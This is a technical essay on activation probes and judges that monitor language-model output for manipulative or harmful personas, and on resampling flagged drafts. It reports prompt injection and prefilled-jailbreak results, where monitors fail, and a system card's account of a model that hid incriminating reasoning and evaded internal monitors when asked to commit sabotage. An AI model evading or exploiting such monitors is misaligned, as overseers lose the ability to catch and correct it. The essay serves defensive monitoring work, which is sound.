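The base rate does vary this much. In *Goodbye Shoggoth*, Dearnaley argued that even if a model's default behaviour were 99.99% free of deceit, a new jailbreak or an unusual input could bring out a very different mix of characters. Small changes of wording can be enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, would give a harmful answer once in 5,000 tries. For the worst of 25 rewordings that were not designed to trick the model, the estimate was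 45%. A single value of *p* for a whole service is therefore an average over very different conversations.

The two settings in the table are invented, and many real detectors can't reach 99% recall at a 5% false positive rate. Gao tested monitors that combined activations with features of the text. The best one, which looked for high-stakes requests, had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of them at a 5% false positive rate. With *p* = 0.001, that would leave a residual risk of about 1 in 2,700, slightly worse than the strict setting in the table.

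Another of Gao's tests went much worse. An AI agent read a document containing a planted malicious instruction, and a probe had to predict from the agent's activations whether the agent would obey. The AUROC was 0.92, yet at the 5% setting the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and regards the test as too small to be conclusive. Still, AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, so it can be high even when recall is poor at the one threshold the operator uses.

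### What a false alarm costs

The case for the sensitive setting assumes that a false alarm does little harm. Out of a million drafts, the sensitive setting catches 290 more bad drafts than the strict one, but it also discards 49,850 more good drafts, or about 172 for each additional bad draft it catches. If a false alarm only means generating a new draft, keeping one false credit warning from a phone company's customer is probably worth the computing time and delay of 172 redraws. It may not be worth that much to catch a draft from a character that is just a little curt.

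If a person has to review every alarm, the strict setting may be better. At two minutes per alarm, the reviews would take about 1,700 hours per million drafts with the sensitive setting and about 27 with the strict one. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of software that screens emails for phishing and sends suspicious ones to analysts. At a false positive rate of 1%, the analysts receive 500 legitimate emails a day. At 1.5% they receive 750, though a test on equal numbers of legitimate and phishing emails would hardly reveal the difference.

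False alarms do more harm when they lead to refusals or bans, because the user bears the consequences. They also add up over a conversation. Gao calculates that if each of 20 harmless steps has an independent 5% chance of an alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one. That is tolerable if an alarm only makes the user wait a moment for a new draft, but not if it leads the company to suspend her account.

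Kramár and colleagues instead chose a high threshold. It minimised a weighted sum of errors in which flagging an ordinary prompt counted ten times as much as missing an attack. Their probes detect harmful requests, so generating a second draft wouldn't solve the problem, and attacks are so rare that nearly everyone affected by a low threshold would be innocent.

Anthropic's system uses both policies. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe flagged about 5.5% of real traffic over one month. That rate was acceptable because a flag only sent the exchange to a second check that used more compute. The system as a whole refused 0.05% of traffic.

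Redrawing also doesn't help when the request itself raises the score, as with the novelist's con man. In *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit*, Dearnaley expected the parts of a network that produce deceit to be active even when the model is used to detect a lie. A customer's question about whether a text message is a scam could therefore raise the score too.

An average false positive rate hides this problem. If every good draft has an independent 5% chance of being flagged, three good drafts in a row will all be flagged for about one request in 8,000. If the detector instead flags every draft for 5% of requests and none for the rest, the average is still 5%, but one request in 20 never gets an answer. The operator should therefore measure *f* separately for different kinds of request. Gao similarly points out that keeping the average false alarm rate across groups of tasks within a limit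 doesn't keep the worst-affected group within it.

### Measuring recall when bad outputs are rare

The sensitive setting is safe only if its recall really is 99%, and recall is harder to measure than precision. To estimate precision, a reviewer can read the flagged drafts and count the bad ones. Recall also depends on how many bad drafts passed, and in the example there are 10 among about 949,000 passed drafts.

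One way around this is to collect bad drafts first and then count how many the detector catches. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent bad drafts is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that still gives a perfect score at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* ≈ 3/*n*

If the detector misses none of *n* bad drafts, the operator can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a recall of 99% at that confidence, the detector has to be tested on at least 299 bad drafts and catch them all. One miss in 299 would raise the upper bound on the miss rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

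Zhang and colleagues' probe for false reports caught all 37 deceptive runs at a false positive rate of 5%. Even if those runs were a fair sample, a perfect score on 37 cases would only support the claim that recall is above 92%.

The cases also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of the same false credit warning are closer to one case than to 300, because a detector that misses one will probably miss most of the others. Each case needs a reliable label, which is hard to get for deception. At a base rate of one in a thousand, someone would have to check about 300,000 drafts to find 300 bad ones.

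### Producing rare failures on purpose

Angell and colleagues developed a way to study rare failures with far fewer samples. They first showed how easily ordinary tests miss these failures by giving 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it wrote only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they drew 10,000 answers to each request.

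Drawing 10,000 answers to every question is expensive. Their method, which uses a standard statistical technique called importance sampling, makes the failures common and then corrects for having done so:

1. Steer the model toward the failure. For harmful requests, they weakened the direction in its activations that leads it to refuse. For sycophancy and hallucination, they added Anthropic's persona vectors.
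2. Draw *k* answers from the steered model and have a judge model mark the bad ones.
3. Weight each bad answer by how much likelier or less likely the original model was to write it than the steered one.
4. Add up the weights and divide by *k*.

As a formula,

*p* ≈ (1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) · P_original(*x*ᵢ) / P_steered(*x*ᵢ)

where *h*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if the judge marks answer *x*ᵢ as bad and 0 if not. Suppose that 100 of 500 steered answers contain a false credit warning, and that the original model was a thousand times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is then 100 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. Drawing 500 answers from the original model would most likely have produced no false warnings at all.

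The weights vary a lot if the steered model is very different from the original, which makes the estimate unreliable. To keep the two close, Angell and colleagues blended the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or steered only the first part of an answer and let the original model finish it. A search procedure picked the strength of the steering and the amount of blending. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling to get matching results, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

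They used the method to measure how often a model fails, not to test a detector. But the same weights could also be used to estimate recall, by dividing the total weight of the bad answers the detector flags by the total weight of all bad answers. The phone company could then test its detector without reading hundreds of thousands of drafts.

A detector for the persona vector used in the steering would fire every time, because the steering adds that vector to the activations. The operator would therefore have to run the finished text through the original, unsteered model and score those activations instead.

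Even then, the steered failures might not resemble the natural ones. In theory, the weights correct for the difference as long as the steered model can write everything that the original can. In practice, a steered model may produce a certain kind of failure so rarely that a sample of 500 will probably contain none of it, and the weights can't make up for its absence. For example, a vector for malice might yield plenty of threats but no polite, false warnings about credit ratings. If the operator built the detector and the steering vector from the same examples, the sampled failures are also likely to be the ones the detector catches most easily, and the test will overstate the detector's recall.

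The researchers also used leading questions to test for sycophancy and hallucination, with 20 per trait, such as whether the model agreed that nine-to-five jobs are outdated. Ordinary questions produced failures too rarely for them to check their estimates. They acknowledge that the judge model makes mistakes, and that a capable misaligned model might write harmful answers that the judge doesn't detect. Those answers would be missing from the estimates of both *p* and recall.

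### Thresholds with a guarantee

Given a set of labelled drafts, an operator could simply choose the threshold that gives the desired error rate on them. That threshold fits the accidents of the sample, so the error rate on new drafts may be higher. Conformal methods add a correction for this. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply one called conformal risk control to monitors that score an answer as the model writes it. To limit the miss rate to ε, the operator collects *n* bad answers and picks the highest threshold for which

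(misses + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

The extra 1 counts the next, unseen bad answer as a miss. With 299 bad answers and a limit of 1%, the detector may miss at most two of them at the chosen threshold. The miss rate, averaged over all the sets of 299 that the operator might have collected, is then no more than 1%.

An operator with an unlucky set could still have a miss rate above 1%. Schirmer and colleagues also offer a stricter version, which keeps the miss rate within the limit for a chosen share of sets, such as 95%. With 299 bad answers, that version allows no misses, which agrees with the 3/*n* rule.

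They tested both versions on solutions to maths problems, using scores from a separate model that checks each step. The miss rate stayed at the chosen level, but the false alarm rate was high when they set a low limit on misses. A guarantee of this kind does not improve the detector, so if the scores of good and bad answers overlap heavily, missing only 1% of the bad ones may require flagging most of the good ones.

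The same approach can limit false alarms instead. *ConformalGuard* compares it with other ways of setting a threshold for a 1% false positive rate. On test data from the same source as the calibration data, the conformal thresholds stayed within the limit, while the others were off by about 1.2 percentage points on average and by 3 points in the worst case reported.

An operator could also bound the residual risk directly. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) does something similar for tasks such as answering questions, by bounding the error rate among the answers the system lets through. For rare failures, this takes far more data than bounding the miss rate. By the 3/*n* rule, bounding the residual risk at 1 in 95,000 would take at least 285,000 passed drafts, none of them bad. Bounding the miss rate takes only 299 bad drafts, which the operator can produce on purpose.

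All these guarantees assume that live drafts come from the same distribution as the calibration drafts. Gao's thresholds for the agents that read planted instructions were meant to allow 10% false alarms, but the rate on the test cases was 18.7% to 20%. Google DeepMind's probes had thresholds set on short prompts, and they flagged up to 82% of harmless long ones. The phone company's traffic would change whenever it launched a new product or a network failure brought in thousands of angry customers.

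Some changes do more damage than others. If bad drafts become more common but otherwise stay the same, the limit on the miss rate still holds because it concerns only bad drafts, but the residual risk rises in proportion to *p*. If the good drafts change, the false alarm rate may rise, and the operator will notice the extra redraws.

A new kind of bad draft is harder to notice. Suppose the sensitive setting works as planned, and then a character appears that the detector never catches and that writes 5% of the bad drafts. Recall falls from 99% to 94%, and the residual risk rises about sixfold, to 1 in 16,000, but the number of alarms stays almost the same.

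## Running the detector on live traffic

A detector that works on stored transcripts may be too slow or too expensive to run on every conversation. On live traffic, it has to score each token as the model writes it and flag bad output before the user reads it or an agent acts on it.

### The cost of scoring a token

Computing activations is expensive, but the model does that anyway. As Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* points out, a model normally uses these numbers and then discards them. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so it needs about two arithmetic operations per number. A forward pass needs about two per parameter:

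probe = 2 × L × d

forward pass ≈ 2 × N

Here L is the number of layers the probe reads, d is the number of components in each layer's activation, and N is the number of parameters in the model. Cunningham and colleagues work through an example with Gemma 3 27B, taking it to have 46 layers of 4,096 components, and compare the probe with a separate 4-billion-parameter model that reads the text. With the model's own work added, the figures are:

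| What runs | Operations per token | Share of the model's own work |
|---|---|---|
| The 27B model, writing | 54 billion | 100% |
| A second 27B model, reading the text | 54 billion | 100% |
| A 4B model, reading the text | 8 billion | 15% |
| A linear probe on all 46 layers | 377,000 | 0.0007% |

A judge as large as the model itself doubles the bill, while the probe's arithmetic is too small to notice.

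Other detectors that use activations can take much more compute. A sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, like the one OpenAI trained for GPT-4o, would need about 17 billion operations per token at a width of 4,096, which is more than the 4B judge needs. An operator who wants only a few of the latents can compute just those. Hollinsworth and colleagues add a hidden question after a reply, which requires extra forward passes. A system could ask it once per reply, but asking it at every token would be impractical.

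### Holding text back

Chat services usually stream, showing each word as the model writes it. If the detector flags a passage that is on the screen, the system can delete it, but the customer may already have read it.

Some delay is built into the scoring. Suppose the phone company uses a moving average with α = 0.1 and a threshold of 4. Ordinary tokens score 2, and each token of the false warning about her credit rating scores 6. After *n* tokens of the warning, the average is

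6 − 4 × 0.9ⁿ

This first exceeds 4 at the seventh token. By then, a system that streams each word as it is generated has shown her most of a ten-token warning.

The usual remedy is a buffer that holds back the latest tokens. If it holds back ten, the detector raises the alarm while the whole warning is still hidden. At 50 tokens per second, that delays the text by a fifth of a second. Holding back a complete 500-token reply would delay it by ten seconds, but the detector could then judge the reply as a whole. With a short buffer, the earlier words are already on the screen, so any new draft has to continue from them.

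OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a way to delay only suspicious replies. Classifiers monitor the activations of the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, in sensitive domains. If the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The system then blocks or resumes the reply.

Streaming also affects how developers should train a probe. Training labels usually apply to a whole conversation, but a reply can begin honestly and turn bad halfway. Suppose two training replies share the same honest opening and only one turns manipulative. Ordinary training pushes the probe toward a score of 50% throughout the opening, because one of the two replies is labeled "bad".

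Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token's error a weight:

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / τ)

Here *z*ₜ is the probe's smoothed score at token *t*, before conversion to a probability, and τ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1, if a bad reply has 100 honest tokens that score −3 and ten manipulative ones that score 3, the honest tokens together carry about 2% of the weight, so the probe is penalised very little for rating them harmless. In a good reply, a token with a mistakenly high score carries most of the weight, which suits a live system where one alarm can stop everything that follows. Of the variants the researchers tried, the probe that combined this weighting with smoothing let through the fewest attacks.

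### Flagging text before it turns bad

A probe trained in this way detects nothing until the bad passage begins. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, tried to provide an earlier warning. Their method, BRT-Align, borrows from reachability analysis, which engineers use to work out the positions from which a vehicle can no longer avoid a crash. BRT-Align treats an offensive reply as the crash and the layer-20 activation at the latest token as the position.

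An existing classifier rates how offensive the text is so far, from 0 to 1. Subtracting that rating from 0.5 gives a safety margin ℓ, which is zero or negative once the text counts as offensive. The value of an activation **a**ₜ is the lowest margin from that token to the end of the reply:

V(**a**ₜ) = min ℓ(**a**ⱼ), over all tokens *j* from *t* to the end

Suppose the ratings at four successive tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The margins are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, so V is −0.4 at all four tokens, including the first, where the text still looks harmless. Karnik and Bansal train a small neural network to predict V from the activation alone. The network has no access to later tokens in live use, so it relies on having learned which activations tend to come before high ratings. The system raises an alarm when the predicted V is zero or below.

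The detector was tested on five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. On average, the first correct alarm came between the 7th and the 12th token, depending on the model, and it reportedly preceded the harmful text by 7 to 10 tokens. In one example, a model was continuing a story in which a stranger approaches a footballer, and the alarm came before the stranger insulted him.

With that much warning, the system might not need a buffer, but the early alarms came with many false ones. On Llama 2 7B, the monitor caught 98% of the replies that ended up offensive and wrongly flagged 25% of the others. A simpler version, trained only on how each reply ended, caught 96% and wrongly flagged 16%, but it usually raised the alarm later.

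Two features of the experiment limit its use to an operator who wants to discard and redraw. The models always chose the most likely next token, so each activation led to one fixed ending. When a model samples at random, the same activation can lead to a good ending or a bad one, so V estimates the risk of a bad one. An early alarm would then discard some drafts that would have turned out well. The study also covered only offensive language, whereas the phone company's false warning is polite. Karnik and Bansal note that their method works with any classifier, so someone could replace the offensiveness rating with a score for manipulation, but the forecasts could be no better than that score.

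### Making an agent wait

An agent acts through tool calls, which are commands that the model writes and other software carries out, such as commands to send an email or change a customer's contract. The software can't run a command until the model has finished writing it, so the system can check the whole command first. The system must finish this check before releasing the command, because an email can't be taken back once it is sent.

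These waits add up over a long task. If a judge takes one second per check and the task has 200 tool calls, judging every call adds more than three minutes. If a probe sends only 5% of the calls to the judge, the judge adds about ten seconds.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a live system that stops agents in this way. It checks the reasoning and actions of GPT-6 Astra for signs that the model is exceeding its authority. When the system pauses a task, ChatGPT may ask the user to review the action before continuing, while a task run through the API stops. OpenAI warns that the system will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks.

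This monitor is closer in purpose to the proposed safeguard than any filter for dangerous requests, because it looks for misbehaviour by the model itself, but it reads what the model writes and not its activations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company runs it whenever Astra uses tools, "with significant compute cost". The card also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to commit sabotage. A probe would take far less compute and wouldn't depend on what the model writes, but OpenAI has not reported using one for this purpose.

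### Checking in two stages

A common compromise is to run a cheap, sensitive probe on everything and send only the flagged drafts to a slower, more precise judge. If the system discards a draft only when both agree, then

*r* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ and *f* = *f*₁ × *f*₂

where *r*₁ and *f*₁ are the probe's recall and false positive rate, and *r*₂ and *f*₂ are the judge's, measured on the drafts that the probe flags. Measuring the judge on all drafts would give misleading figures, because the flagged ones are harder to tell apart.

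Suppose again that one draft in a thousand is manipulative and that the phone company's probe catches 99% of these at a false positive rate of 5%. A judge confirms 95% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones. For a million drafts:

| | Probe alone | Probe, then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 94% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| Bad drafts missed | 10 | 60 |
| Good drafts discarded | 49,950 | 999 |
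| Precision | 2% | 48% |
| Residual risk | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 17,000 |

The judge reads only about 5% of the drafts and saves nearly 49,000 good ones, but it also releases 50 bad drafts that the probe had caught. Because it can only overturn the probe's flags, it can never raise recall. If a flag leads to a refusal or a banned account, the trade is probably worth it. If a flag only leads to a new draft, the company may do better to use the probe alone, except for requests like the novelist's, where new drafts keep getting flagged.

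A judge that reads only text would also tend to overrule the probe where the probe is most useful, when the text gives no sign of a lie. A false denial of a hidden goal is one example.

There are two published ways around the veto. Cunningham and colleagues combine the scores for every exchange that the probe passes on:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × judge score

With a probe score of 4, a judge score of −2 and a threshold of 0, the final score is 1.3, so the flag stands even though the judge's score is below the threshold. Kramár and colleagues instead use two thresholds. Their system clears prompts that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the judge. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the system made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

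Combining a probe with a small text classifier also helps because they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier agreed less in their scores on attempted attacks than two text classifiers did. The probe and the small text classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone.

### Systems that companies have built

Google has put probes into the versions of Gemini that the public uses, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for their main experiments costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge each prompt. These are some of its error rates in tests, next to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash:

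| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 9% | 9% |
| Attacks spread over several messages, missed | 26% | 14% |
| Attacks hidden in a story, missed | 42% | 21% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 7% | 14% |
| Other short harmless prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The probe matches the much larger judge on plain attacks but does far worse when the attacker disguises the request. It also reads only the user's input, so it can't distinguish between drafts of the model's reply.

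Anthropic's probe does score the reply as the model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems for blocking information about weapons, with compute measured against the oldest:

| System | Compute | Serious breaches per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for the prompt and the reply | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One text classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
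| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The compute savings are large and clear. The ranking by security is less certain, because the last system's rate is based on one serious breach in about 198,000 attempts and the second system's on two. The researchers measured the last system's refusal rate by running it in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month.

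They also learned that bugs in the surrounding software can let attacks through even when the classifier works. The phone company would face the same problem if a software update cut the connection between the model and the detector without anyone noticing. Its system should hold back any draft that has no score, instead of treating a missing score as low.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's two-tier monitoring system on difficult cases and measured recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. It gives no false positive rate alongside these figures, though it acknowledges that its safeguards can interfere with harmless use. In every round of testing reported at launch, the UK AI Security Institute found, often within hours, ways around the cybersecurity safeguards that worked across many requests.

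### From dangerous content to unwanted characters

The Google and Anthropic probes and OpenAI's activation classifiers detect dangerous requests and content, and none of these companies has reported using them to detect a persona. The engineering carries over to that task, though. A company can score every token of a very large service with almost no extra compute, pause a stream in time, and reserve a more compute-intensive judge for a few cases.

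The error rates of classifiers for forbidden topics don't carry over to a detector of unwanted characters. A recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous whoever writes it, and developers can list forbidden topics and generate thousands of examples of each. Whether a sentence about credit ratings is manipulative depends on whether it is true and why the model wrote it. Reliably labeled examples are therefore much scarcer for unwanted characters, and there are none for a character that nobody foresaw.

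One alternative is to train a detector only on normal activations and have it flag anything unusual. EleutherAI, a research group, tried this on versions of Mistral 7B that answered correctly when the prompt contained certain names and followed an unreliable rule when it contained others. The most successful live method measured how far a new activation was from the normal average, relative to the usual spread in each direction. If one component normally varies by 1 and another by 10, a difference of 5 counts for much more in the first.

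The average AUROC was 0.87 when the detector had to judge each case as it arrived. The best method that could also use the unlabelled test cases as a batch averaged 0.94. Oddities that look minor individually can form a visible cluster together, which suggests that an operator should also analyse past traffic for characters the live detector missed.

Running the detector on live traffic requires storing activations, which takes a lot of space. At two bytes per number, the activations from all 46 layers in the Gemma example take about 377 kilobytes per token, or nearly 190 megabytes for a 500-token reply. Storing one layer's average over the reply takes only 8 kilobytes, but the average could hide a short manipulative passage.

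### Who can run a detector

Running this kind of detector requires access to the model's activations, so in practice only the developer or someone hosting a model with downloadable weights can do it. If the phone company rents a closed model, it receives only text and has to rely on the provider to do the scoring. It could instead host an open model itself, or probe an open model's activations while it reads the closed model's transcripts, as Zhang and colleagues did with Gemini transcripts. Probing a second model can pick up evidence in the text, but not information that was only in the first model's activations.

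Whoever runs the detector also has to maintain it. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ from model to model, and it did not provide them for Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model. A customer who rents the model can't measure the detector's recall without seeing which replies it flags. For testing, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute live access to its classifiers' verdicts, which it says real attackers would not have.

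## Discarding the output and sampling again

Once the detector has flagged a draft, the system needs something else to show the user. The simplest plan is to let the model try again, up to a limit of K drafts:

1. Draw a draft from the model.
2. Score it with the detector.
3. If the score is below the threshold, release the draft and stop.
4. Otherwise discard it. If the model has written fewer than K drafts, go back to step 1.
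5. If all K drafts have failed, use a fallback, such as a fixed message.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested nearly the same loop at DeepMind, using a classifier that scored the text for toxicity. They allowed up to four drafts, and if all four failed, they released the one with the lowest score. They collected 25 continuations for each prompt. The loop cut the share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 44% to 5%. For toxic prompts, the share fell only from 87% to 31%.

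### What the loop selects

Let P(*x*) be the probability that the model answers a given prompt with the text *x*, and let A be the probability that a fresh draft passes the detector. The system releases *x* on the first draw with probability P(*x*), on the second with probability (1 − A)P(*x*), because the first draft must have failed, and so on. If *x* passes the detector and there is no limit on draws, the total is

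P(*x*) + (1 − A)P(*x*) + (1 − A)²P(*x*) + … = P(*x*) / A

The loop samples from the model's own distribution, restricted to outputs that the detector passes, so any other output has probability zero. A limit of *K* draws multiplies every probability by the same factor, 1 − (1 − A)ᴷ, where *A* is the chance that a single draw passes. The released answers therefore keep the same proportions.

This means the loop can't improve the model's writing. If one acceptable answer is twice as likely as another, it stays twice as likely. The loop also removes whatever the detector flags by mistake. Suppose 40% of the phone company's honest drafts mention a real fee for leaving early, and the detector flags half of those because they sound discouraging. If it flags no other honest drafts, the share of honest answers that mention the fee falls from 40% to 25%, and more customers first learn about the fee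 from their last bill.

Welbl and colleagues found this kind of side effect with toxicity. Their methods for reducing toxic text also made the model worse at writing about marginalised groups, partly because of the classifiers. A widely used toxicity classifier rated some of the model's ordinary outputs as probably toxic, and these contained the word "gay" about six times as often as the ordinary outputs overall.

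### How many drafts it takes

A draft passes if it is bad and the detector misses it, or if it is good and the detector doesn't flag it:

A = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)

The system always draws once, and with probability 1 − A it has to start over. The expected number of draws E therefore satisfies E = 1 + (1 − A)E, which gives

E = 1 / A

The sensitive detector from the phone company example has *r* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.05. With a base rate of *p* = 0.001, A = 0.00001 + 0.94905 = 0.94906, so the loop needs 1.05 draws on average. This uses about 5% more computing and reduces the share of bad answers from one in 1,000 to one in 95,000, the residual risk worked out earlier.

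Real base rates may be higher. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) looked at prompts that models answered harmlessly when they always chose the most likely token. When the models answered the same prompts at a temperature of 2, which makes token choice very random, 0.72% to 1.40% of the answers were harmful. At *p* = 0.01, the loop would still take only 1.06 draws on average, and it would release a bad answer about once in 9,400 times.

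### When the conversation calls for the bad character

Now suppose a user has spent hours leading the model into speaking as a god, and 999 of every 1,000 fresh drafts would be in that voice. The detector is the same, but *p* is now 0.999:

A = 0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.00999 + 0.00095 = 0.01094

An unlimited loop takes 1 / 0.01094 ≈ 91 draws on average. Of the drafts that pass, 0.00999 / 0.01094 ≈ 91% are bad. The detector still catches 99% of bad drafts, but the loop draws again after each catch, so it usually ends when the detector misses one.

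A limit on the number of draws prevents most of this. The probability of releasing a bad output within K draws is the probability that anything passes, times the bad share of what passes:

P(bad release) = [1 − (1 − A)ᴷ] × *p*(1 − *r*) / A

With K = 3, the first factor is 1 − 0.98906³ ≈ 0.0325, so the result is 0.0325 × 0.913 ≈ 3%. In nearly all other cases the system uses its fallback. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same formula for the opposite purpose, to find how often repeated sampling ends in a correct answer.

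| Most draws allowed | Ordinary conversation: fallback used | Bad conversation: bad output released | Bad conversation: fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 3.0% | 96.8% |
| 10 | almost never | 9.5% | 90% |
| 100 | almost never | 61% | 33% |
| No limit | never | 91% | never |

In an ordinary conversation, almost all the benefit of resampling comes from the second and third draws. In the bad conversation, each early draw adds about one percentage point of risk and very little chance of a good answer.

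This only works if the fallback is safe. Welbl and colleagues released the lowest-scoring of three failed drafts. Doing that in this conversation would almost always release a bad draft, because all three are bad 99.7% of the time. That may be part of why their loop did so much worse on toxic prompts.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar limit in programming. They had models write code until it passed a set of tests, then checked the passing code against a much more thorough set. A correct program earned 1 point, and a faulty one that had passed the first tests lost between 0 and 8 points. Even with no penalty for computing, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For a weak model with heavily penalized errors, the best number could be zero. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a faulty program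 is more likely to pass the tests on a hard problem.

The phone company can apply the same reasoning. Let B be the benefit of releasing a good answer and C the cost of releasing a bad one, both compared with using the fallback. Another draw is worthwhile, ignoring computing costs, if

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) × B > *p*(1 − *r*) × C

If one manipulative answer does as much harm as 100 good answers do good, this holds only while *p* is below about 49%.

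The company doesn't know *p* for a given conversation, but every flag is evidence about it. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is like the one with the god, and the rest have a base rate of 0.001. After one flagged draft, the probability that this is a bad conversation is about 2%. After two it is 27%, and after three it is 88%. So a third draw is worthwhile after two flags, but a fourth isn't after three. These figures hold only if false alarms are independent. They aren't independent for the novelist who asked for a con man's speech, because her request itself raises the score, and three flags in a row show only that.

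### Why errors repeat

Sampling again changes only the random choices. The prompt, the model and the detector stay the same, so anything in the conversation that led to an error the first time is still there.

Iyengar shows that an average success rate can be misleading when some problems are much harder than others. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from a standard maths test 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer 1 − 0.73¹⁰ ≈ 96% of the time. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, even with repeated attempts.

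Average recall can hide the same pattern in a detector. Suppose the phone company tests its detector on 100 kinds of conversation, with equally many manipulative drafts from each. The detector catches all of them in 99 kinds and none in the last, so its measured recall is 99%. In that last kind, every manipulative draft passes on the first draw. Resampling slightly increases the share of released drafts that are manipulative, because the system still discards 5% of the honest ones. If half of the fresh drafts are manipulative, 51% of the released ones are.

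Recall on live traffic may also differ greatly from the measured recall. Suppose each kind of conversation is equally common, but half of the drafts in the last kind are manipulative, compared with one in 1,000 in the others. Then most manipulative drafts come from the kind in which the detector misses everything, so it catches only about 17% of them overall.

The detector could well fail in the same conversations where the base rate of unwanted characters is high, because an unusual conversation can both bring out an unusual character and produce activations unlike those the detector learned from. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed a scripted conversation about chakras, the direction that had separated true answers from false ones reversed. A detector built on that direction would have ranked the false answers above the true ones on every redraw.

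Adding more detectors helps less than one might expect, because the same output can fool many of them. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. A majority vote can even make the accepted answers worse on average, if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. For example, if voting raises the acceptance rate from 30% to 36% for wrong answers and from 80% to 84% for right ones, a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong. Voting among real judges had this effect on the maths problems but not on a set of science questions.

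The operator can find such gaps by collecting many bad drafts from each of many prompts and calculating recall for each prompt. If the detector misses about 1% of bad drafts on every prompt, redrawing and a small cap will work roughly as calculated. If it misses nearly all of them on a few prompts, only a different detector will help with those prompts.

### Where to cut

The system doesn't have to discard the whole answer. Suppose the phone company's model writes 100 honest tokens about the notice period and the form, then a 20-token sentence saying that people usually come to regret cancelling. It then starts a false warning about credit ratings, and the alarm goes off at the seventh token of the warning. If the score began to rise with the sentence about regret, there are three obvious places to restart:

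| What the system discards | Tokens lost | Where the next draft starts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | 127 | After the customer's question |
| The last sentence | 7 | After the sentence about regret |
| Everything since the score began to rise | 27 | After the honest part |

Discarding the last sentence is cheapest, but it keeps the sentence about regret, and the model treats that as evidence of who is speaking. Suppose a manipulative character is 50 times as likely as an honest one to write it. If the probability of the manipulative character was 0.001 before the sentence, it is now

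50 × 0.001 / (50 × 0.001 + 0.999) ≈ 4.8%

A second sentence of the same kind would raise it to 71%. The next draft would then be much more likely to turn manipulative again, even though the detector had removed the worst part.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SAFFRON-1*, measured how hard it is to recover from a bad opening. They asked Llama 3 8B for something harmful and forced its answer to start with ten tokens of compliance, such as "Step 1: Prepare the content:". The attack succeeded 89.7% of the time. Sampling several continuations and keeping the one that a safety model rated best reduced this to 58.2%. Their method, which uses a model that rates every possible next token at once, reduced it to 40.9% for the same amount of computing. Two more elaborate search methods did worse than sampling several continuations because they used so much of their computing on calls to the safety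 model.

An attacker chose those openings, so they are probably harder to recover from than an accidental slip. The system should still restart from a point before the unwanted character appeared. *RAIN* (2023), an early method that rewinds a model during generation, was motivated by the same concern that one bad token leads to others.

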